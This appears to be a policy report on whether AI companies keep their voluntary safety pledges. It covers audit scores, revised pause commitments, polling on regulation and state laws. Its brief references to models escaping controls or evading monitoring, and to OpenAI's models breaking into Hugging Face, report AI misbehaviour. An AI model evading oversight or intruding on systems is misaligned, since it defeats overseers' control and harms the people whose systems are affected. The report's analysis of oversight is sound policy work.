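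The studies also tested self-regulation under favorable conditions, because every scheme in them operated alongside existing law. Inspectors could visit a chemical plant whether or not its owner had signed the code, and the nuclear commission could close a reactor. Even so, Responsible Care did not measurably reduce pollution. The accord has no federal regulator of that kind behind it, so its signatories have less reason to keep their word than the chemical companies had. It has the best chance of preventing conspicuous accidents, the one area where Responsible Care seems to have worked.

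The accord's signatories have committed to outside audits faster than the chemical industry did. American chemical manufacturers took about 15 years to go from adopting a code to requiring outside certification, while the AI companies promised to hire auditors within about three months. But researchers could test the effect of the chemical industry's certification only because they had nearly ten years of data from before it began. If the AI companies don't consistently record now how often their models escape controls or evade monitoring, nobody will be able to tell later whether the auditors made a difference.

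## Whether AI companies have kept their safety pledges

AI companies file no equivalent of the emissions reports that let economists test Responsible Care, so evidence about their pledges comes from their own publications, leaks and a few admissions. This evidence shows that companies have kept some pledges and broken others. Many more can't be classed as either, because the company openly rewrote them or outsiders could never have checked them.

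### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, is the most detailed check so far. It scored 16 companies: the seven that made the commitments in July 2023, eight that joined that September (including Nvidia and Palantir), and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published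 by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from vague wording in the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent). Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was about 53 percent.

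The companies did best on pledges that took little work or benefited them. They averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues also gave the points to the half of the companies that made no models producing either. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. They averaged only 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17 percent on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The chemical companies similarly seem to have kept the part of their code that protected their own interests and neglected the rest.

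Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. The gap may be a selection effect rather than a result of membership. The Forum's six members were already the leading developers and had all signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what the commitments required. Nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, so the results also can't be used to measure how much any of them changed because of its promise.

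### What a score based on disclosure misses

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without saying so. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments never required companies to publish what they did. Companies also sometimes have good reason not to, since describing exactly how they guard their model weights would help thieves. The 17 percent average is therefore poor evidence that the weights were badly protected, and much better evidence that the public couldn't tell how well they were protected.

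Points can also be misleading. OpenAI received all three points for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An employee said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. This was fair to the companies, but it meant that a company could keep its points by publishing its good practices and staying quiet about the bad ones.

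The scores also did not reflect conduct that contradicted the pledges. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

Some promises were worded so vaguely that companies could easily meet them with weak measures. The companies had promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programs that paid for such reports. But the programs excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories, told Transformer that even a program with many exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

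These scores also reflect only the documents available when they were assigned. Stanford HAI found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Scores based on newer documents might therefore be lower even if the companies' conduct hadn't changed.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey to collect evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged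 the six areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

These grades measure safety practice in general, so a company could earn a good one without having promised anything. They also share a weakness with the White House scores. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. The five companies that answered its survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade.

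The panel may also be stricter than most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls. That objection may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

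The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. They wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies' documents and the evidence in the index show that the four changes differ considerably.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

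Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could help a well-funded group make a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry have defenses such a group couldn't get past. On its own, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it designed mainly against attackers with modest resources.

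Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in its announcement. The danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, and a RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

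The policy also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But the policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise to avoid a harm it expected but had not yet seen.

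Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained theirs, it will delay until it matches them. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with one careless competitor. According to the index, the policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its rivals', although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve when that comparison plays a major role. An April update, listed by Anthropic (2026), clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It already had that freedom before it gave up its obligation to pause.

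The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word when it rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. However, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, published the new text with its reasons, and hadn't announced that any model had reached a point where the old text required a pause. The timing is still uncomfortable, because two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was becoming harder to rule out.

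The old policy did affect Anthropic's conduct while it lasted. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it developed to comply with the policy, and at a reasonable cost. In 2024 it had admitted small breaches, including finishing a round of tests three days late. Anthropic's account of its motives isn't independent evidence, but it fits the earlier model, in which a sincere leader keeps a voluntary pledge until doing so becomes too burdensome.

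The same model can show why a right to revise a pledge is so damaging. With the earlier invented figures, either leader loses 100 by keeping the pledge. An insincere leader who secretly breaches it loses 40 in expected goodwill, while a sincere one loses 110 because he also values his word at 70. Now suppose that either leader can instead announce a revision, which loses him 30 in goodwill for certain. The sincere leader also minds breaking his word this way, but less than in secret, so suppose he loses another 20, or 50 in all. Both leaders now lose least by revising. Even an observer who was certain of the leader's sincerity would therefore no longer have any reason to believe the pledge once the company could revise it on these terms.

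### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI changed its framework earlier, in April 2025. The new version says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Any adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The change weakened OpenAI's promise without abandoning it, because these conditions limit any adjustment and the framework still provides for halting development at its highest danger level.

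OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the update as stricter, with "stronger requirements" for reducing risk and a sharper focus on the dangers that matter most. Its opening did not mention that the safeguards could now depend on a competitor's behavior.

The evidence on the other two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, is thinner. Future of Life Institute reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. Their findings don't show the old and new wording side by side, so readers can't easily check these expert judgments. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before a model is released to the public, but it doesn't clearly identify that body. Under Meta's new framework,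 also from April 2026, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to deploy a model, and the reviewers found that the board has no power over that decision.

The reviewers recorded no stated reason for either change. Like Anthropic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help, according to Semafor. This would explain why his company might avoid promising to pause alone, but he wasn't explaining a particular change in its framework.

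These four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop but let companies change their approach if they published their reasons. A company that replaces a firm threshold with a weaker one can therefore claim to have kept the Seoul pledge, which makes it hard to say what the pledge required.

The reviewers wanted every company to treat its promise to pause as binding whatever its rivals did, and warned that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. Companies may resist because, as in the earlier two-company table, the only company to keep its word earns the least. But conditional promises have a similar weakness, because if each company waits for the others to be careful first, none of them has to start.

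California law now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained how they meet their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Separating the documents is sensible, but it may leave the most ambitious promises in the voluntary frameworks, which nobody enforces.

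### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to new products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. That summer Altman restated the pledge as 20 percent of computing resources for safety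 work across the company. This is a different promise, because the 20 percent could include routine work such as filtering ChatGPT's answers.

The wording made the original promise hard to test. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units by July 2027, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. After ten months, the team should have received a little over 4. If it had received only 1, it would have been far behind that schedule, but OpenAI could still have said that it would deliver most of the total later. The remaining 19 units would also have become easier to deliver as the company's computing power grew. If it had grown to 1,000 units, they would have been less than 2 percent of it.

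OpenAI published neither the total computing power nor the team's share. The team lasted less than a year of the planned four, so anyone who took the pledge as a promise to that team can reasonably call it broken. Outsiders can't know how much computing power went to the same research elsewhere in the company, and the four years aren't over yet.

### Broken, revised or uncheckable

The table classifies the main examples. It leaves out the pledges that companies plainly kept, such as publishing what their models can do.

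| Pledge | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France (Seoul commitments) | Mistral and Z.ai had published none by June 2026 | Broken |
| Test models every three months (Anthropic's 2023 policy) | Anthropic finished one round three days late and said so | Broken, trivially |
| Pause if safeguards can't keep up (Anthropic) | Removed in February 2026, with reasons | Openly revised |
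| Apply safeguards whatever rivals do (OpenAI) | Conditions added in April 2025 | Openly revised |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) | Eleven of 16 companies disclosed nothing that earned a point | Mostly uncheckable |
| Empower trust and safety teams (White House, 2023) | No agreed meaning | Uncheckable |
| Give 20 percent of computing power to Superalignment (OpenAI) | Team disbanded, figures never published | Broken to the team, amount uncheckable |

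The clearest breach is Z.ai's failure to publish a safety framework, because the pledge it signed at Seoul, under its former name Zhipu.ai, named an action and a deadline that anyone could check. Many other companies did publish. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 with their own frameworks in 2025, though it found that implementation can be mixed. Breaches of precise promises are easier to prove, so a list of proven breaches tends to favor companies that promised something vague. The December deadlines added to the White House accord are a step toward more precise promises.

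Revised pledges are best counted separately from kept and broken ones. Counting a revision as a breach would discourage companies from correcting mistakes or admitting that a test was useless, while counting it as compliance would let a company escape any promise by announcing the change in advance. A separate category avoids both problems as long as the direction and timing of each change are also considered, because a promise that a company weakens just as it begins to matter gave the public much less protection than it seemed to.

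### Do the more trusted companies keep their promises?

Seven companies appear in both the White House scores and the August 2026 poll of young Americans' trust in technology executives. The table shows both results for each company. Palantir's poll result is for its chief executive, Alex Karp.

| Company | Trust in its chief executive, 2026 | Trust rank | White House score, end of 2024 | Score rank |
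|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 35% | 1 | 73% | 4 |
| OpenAI | 31% | 2 | 83% | 1 |
| Meta | 29% | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| Nvidia | 26–29% | 4 | 50% | 6 |
| Google | 26% | 5 | 77% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 24% | 6 | 80% | 2 |
| Palantir | 19% | 7 | 37% | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. It equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. The differences here are 3, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 0, so D is 38 and the correlation is 1 − 228/336, or about 0.32.

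This looks like a weak tendency for the more trusted companies to have better records, but two unrelated rankings of seven companies would agree at least this well about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on Palantir, which comes last on both lists. Among the other six companies, the correlation is −0.09, which is practically zero. With the Future of Life Institute's scores, the correlation is negative (−0.4) across the five companies that have an executive in the poll, because Anthropic has the best score and the least trusted leader of the five.

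With so few companies, the true relationship could be strongly positive, absent or moderately negative. The trust ratings, apart from Palantir's, are also so close that a different sample might reorder the middle of the table. Palantir and Nvidia may have scored badly partly because some commitments, such as guarding model weights, suit companies that build frontier models much better than those that mostly do other things.

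The dates are also a problem, because the scores cover documents published by the end of 2024, while the poll took place about 20 months later, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both revised their frameworks. To learn whether trust predicts compliance, researchers would need to measure trust first. Here trust was measured second, so even a perfect correlation could mean only that people had noticed which companies kept their promises.

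## Whether distrust of AI leaders leads to binding rules

Even if trust in an executive is a poor guide to whether a company will keep its promises, distrust might still make AI safer by leading voters to demand a law. A law with a large enough penalty would work regardless of who ran the companies. Large majorities of Americans want binding rules, but distrust isn't the only reason. In September 2026, distrust also became an argument against a slowdown that the companies supported.

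### Support for rules

The Quinnipiac poll that found 74 percent of Americans distrusting AI leaders also asked about regulation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the 1,202 adults surveyed thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and that 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation. A vast majority also favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed the technology down. The benchmarks question is the most informative of these because it includes a drawback, and almost anyone will agree that safety matters when no drawback is mentioned.

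Many people who want guardrails don't distrust AI leaders. In the same poll, 24 percent of respondents had some or a lot of trust in them, and at most 9 percent didn't think guardrails were important. So at least 15 percent, more than half of those who trusted the leaders, also thought guardrails were important. They may trust the current executives but worry about their successors or a careless rival.

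Democrats and Republicans differ less on regulating AI than in their confidence in it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the parties had switched positions, with 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans confident. Strict regulation of AI had the support of 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans. Distrust would predict a gap in that direction, but it is less than half as wide as the 12-point gap in confidence. This is a rough test because the survey asked about confidence in AI, not in the people who build it.

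Other polls with different wording give similar majorities. In May 2026, Fox News found that 40 percent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent thought it very urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

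CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not end it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC that asked what the government's priorities should be. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

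### Who should do the overseeing

Americans agree much less about who should enforce the rules. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports a Just Capital online survey that asked 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026 who should monitor AI safety. The most popular answer, with 23 percent, was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. An industry coalition of AI technology leaders got 18 percent, an international board of industry experts 13 percent, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11 percent, while 20 percent weren't sure. Just Capital's summary attributes the 23 percent to daily AI users, but it seems to be the figure for all respondents, because the 18 percent beside it covers all of them.

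Three of those options give industry people a large role, and together they drew 42 percent. That doesn't necessarily show more support for self-policing than Verasight's June survey, where 15 percent wanted AI companies to have the final say in a dispute over safety, because monitoring a model is a smaller power than having the final say over it. One of the three options also put Congress in charge of the industry body. Just Capital's respondents were not a random sample either, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

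People who use AI every day were friendlier to the industry, and 29 percent of them chose the coalition. But 78 percent of them also supported pausing or slowing development to evaluate each new model more carefully, compared with 72 percent of all adults. Using AI seems to make people more willing to let the industry check itself without making them less cautious.

The order changes again when a survey offers scientists as an option. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of highly advanced AI systems. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Two months later, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

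Specific powers to regulate AI poll better than the institutions that would hold them. Verasight found that 89 percent of adults supported independent review of AI systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. A legislator who wanted a popular bill would do better to emphasize what inspectors may do than which agency employs them.

### Confidence in the government

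The public also doubts that the government can regulate AI effectively. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in their government to do so. Five percent had a great deal or quite a bit, 20 percent had some, 41 percent had not too much and 26 percent had none. The share with little or no confidence rose from 62 percent in August 2024 to 67 percent, and the whole increase was in people with none. A Fox News poll in early 2026 found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

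Americans who lack confidence in the government to regulate AI may think it is incompetent, or they may think it is competent but unwilling. The second explanation fits more of the evidence, since it would be odd for people who thought regulators were incompetent to ask for more regulation. In March 2026, 74 percent of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, complained that there was "no handling of the issue" because the president would let companies do whatever they wanted. She would presumably tell a pollster that she had no confidence in the government, and she wants more regulation because of it.

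The party figures also suggest that people are judging the present administration. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI since Trump returned to office. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two thirds of the 2,064 people polled in May doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided.

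Even so, low confidence in the government limits how much a law could increase trust in a company's promises. A voter who thinks the regulator won't enforce the law has no more reason to expect a company to meet a legal duty than to keep a voluntary commitment.

### Whether pledges weaken the demand for law

Companies may make voluntary promises to avoid regulation, which works only if the promises make other people less eager for a law. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) built a mathematical model of a company, a group of activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. When there is a regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent regulation, and the activists continue their boycott to make regulation more likely.

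Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for regulation among three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. According to Malhotra (2019), the researchers asked people how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. Some pledges were deep (packaging with 70 percent recycled content) and others shallow (30 percent), and either every company or only half took part.

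Modest pledges reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised. In simulated political contests based on these results, supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies promised nothing, 16 percent when the whole industry made a shallow pledge, and 4 percent when it made a deep one. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore gets most of the benefit from a weak pledge, as long as every company signs it.

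The White House accord is fairly weak but fairly broad, even though Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign companies did not sign it. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, the missing signatures may do more than the accord's vague wording to keep up pressure for a law.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two studies of real companies' promises, with more than 2,800 American participants. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a law that would make shops charge a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges improved people's view of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but had no significant effect on support for the law. They also didn't make Coca-Cola more persuasive when it took a side on the law.

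In the other study, Kim, Macey and Underhill chose a subject on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, a class of insecticides that harms bees. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, endorsed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, to limit these chemicals. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Two opposite effects seem to have mostly cancelled out. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, which was associated with more support for them, but they also thought companies were already fixing the problem, which was associated with less.

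Kim, Macey and Underhill also repeated one of the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which a whole industry acts together, and found no effect on support for regulation in the full sample. Among participants who had paid attention to the key information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100. This weakens the evidence for the original result, but only for ordinary members of the public. They say their studies can't show whether voluntary efforts help companies that lobby regulators directly.

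Other evidence on public opinion is mixed. Kim, Macey and Underhill describe an earlier study in which individual companies' commitments moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) explains that commitments could instead reduce support if people think the private sector is managing the problem well enough. The effect probably depends on whether a pledge makes a law look achievable or unnecessary.

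*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* examined distrust more directly, in an experiment with a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss voters. It tested how they responded to accusations that companies were greenwashing, or pretending to be kinder to the environment than they are. The accusations made participants think self-regulation was less effective, but this increased their demand for government regulation only under certain conditions. People who stop believing an industry's promises don't automatically want a law instead. Some may decide that the problem is unimportant, or that the government would do no better.

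These experiments all concern the environment. A pledge is probably less likely to displace the law on AI, because support for AI rules starts very high. If the accord reduced the 81 percent who put safety first by 2 points, or even by 10, a large majority would remain. But a few dozen officials can stop a bill. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest pledges worked on officials too, and the accord's main audience was the White House.

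### The pause proposal of September 2026

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing new rules for AI. By the end of the weekend, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX had all endorsed a possible pause in development. According to Olson, global stock markets dipped the following Monday as investors considered what a slowdown might do to economic growth.

Critics responded at once, and one of their main objections was the companies' support. White House officials, including David Sacks, had repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but still objected to the result, writing "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". By this argument, a rule that the largest companies want will probably entrench them, so their support is a reason to distrust it.

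Complying with rules has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company could support the rule purely because it keeps the startup out of the market.

A pause could protect the leaders more directly. Suppose the best laboratory's models score 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's score 80, and in the next six months the leader would gain 10 points and the rival 15. The leader's advantage would shrink from 20 points to 15 without a pause, but would stay at 20 if everyone stopped for those six months.

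Olson says American businesses could also lose out. Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and other business leaders favor open-weight models, which companies can run and adapt themselves, usually at lower cost. Chinese startups make most of the best ones. China probably wouldn't join a voluntary pause, so any serious attempt to control AI might lead Washington to ban or restrict Chinese models. American businesses would then lose a cheap alternative to the models of the laboratories that had proposed the pause.

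An observer who knows little about the details of a rule can also reasonably treat a company's endorsement as evidence that the rule helps the company. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 90 percent chance of endorsing a rule that would help it and a 30 percent chance of endorsing one that would hurt it. An observer who first thinks the two kinds of rule are equally likely should raise the probability that this rule helps the company from 50 to 75 percent after the endorsement. The reasoning holds even if everyone at the company is honest.

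However, the observer learns only that the rule probably helps the company, and a rule can help both the company and the public. A careful laboratory that wants to test its models for longer would benefit from a law making its rivals do the same, because being careful would no longer put it at a disadvantage. In the earlier two-company table, both companies earned more when both kept their pledge than when both broke it. Each would therefore have good reason to lobby for a fine for breaking the pledge, as would people who could be harmed by a disaster the companies caused.

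The details of a rule decide who gains. If a pause covers only models that would exceed the present frontier, the leading laboratory in the example stays at 100 while its rival climbs to 95, leaving a 5-point lead, smaller than if nobody had paused. Legislators can similarly limit paperwork. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. A critic who worries about capture has good reason to demand such exemptions but much less reason to oppose every rule.

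Rejecting the rule also doesn't take power away from the companies. Two weeks after he and others dismissed the laboratories' proposals, Sacks praised an accord that lets the companies decide how much monitoring is enough. If the companies would use a law to serve their own interests, they can surely do the same with a promise that they wrote and nobody enforces.

Groups with no stake in the laboratories' success have drawn a different conclusion from the same worry. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump about the confidential framework for testing new models. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the free-market right. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies might "enable regulatory capture", and that the secrecy threatened public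 trust. They proposed publishing the framework, partly so that Congress could use it when writing a law.

Many ordinary people also suspect the industry of writing rules for its own benefit and want an outsider to check its models. In Verasight's June survey, 43 percent thought that the companies' proposals mainly served the companies, and 89 percent supported independent review before release, so at least 32 percent of the sample must have held both views.

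The companies' endorsement doesn't seem to have turned ordinary people against a slowdown, either. Just Capital found 72 percent support for pausing or slowing in August, before the endorsement, and Quinnipiac found nearly 8 in 10 in favor of slowing or stopping in late September, after it. The questions differed, so the figures can't show that support grew, but they show no sign of a collapse. The distrust that obstructed the pause came mainly from officials, investors and competing businesses, who had more influence over the outcome. Olson concluded that lack of trust in the companies made swift oversight unlikely.

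### The Senate and the states

On 29 September, while the six executives were at the White House to sign the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Quinnipiac published its 91 percent figure the next day.

The bill might well have failed without the accord, because Trump had already resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. The accord's timing does suggest that it displaced the bill, and a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal described the voluntary measures as coming "in lieu of new federal rules". But the accord only gave the bill's opponents something to cite.

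A majority of this size can lose in Congress partly because neither party is competing for it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, although 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of it. Voters who distrust AI companies can also support candidates who promise to stop a data center but may have no opinion about safety tests. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March, and many candidates from both parties ran against the expansion of AI in the midterm elections.

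The states have done more. The table summarizes three laws that apply to the developers of frontier models.

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

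Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its law makes the accord's third layer, the external auditor, a legal requirement.

Some politicians have openly cited distrust as a reason to regulate. Bernie Sanders objected to leaving decisions to a few of the richest people in the world, and Senator Richard Blumenthal's office accused OpenAI of putting profit first. But they were criticizing the companies, not explaining why a particular law had passed. It is harder to tell whether distrust influenced state legislators. California's law was in force before the trial of Musk's lawsuit and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so those scandals can't have caused it. Distrust was already widespread by then, however. In November 2025, 70 percent of likely voters distrusted AI companies to give safety adequate priority, according to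 Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for a progressive campaign group.

National distrust can't explain why these three states acted and most others didn't. Democrats control the legislatures of all three, and in the Demand Progress poll 78 percent of Democrats distrusted the companies, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. The polls can't show whether distrust leads to law where it is strongest or Democratic legislators are more willing to regulate any industry, since both explanations fit this pattern equally well.

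The laws apply to every developer above a certain size, regardless of its leaders' character, and most of their duties concern what outsiders can find out. The fines are small for companies like these. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. In the earlier model, a penalty this small would hardly change an insincere leader's decision. If these laws make companies keep their word, they will probably do it by raising the chance that somebody notices a breach, through incident reports, protected whistleblowers and, in Illinois, the auditors.

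## Whether auditors or costly actions can replace trust

Most safety pledges have no state law behind them, so someone who distrusts the executives needs evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty. An outside auditor might supply it, or the company might make a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse.

### What happened when plants paid their own auditors

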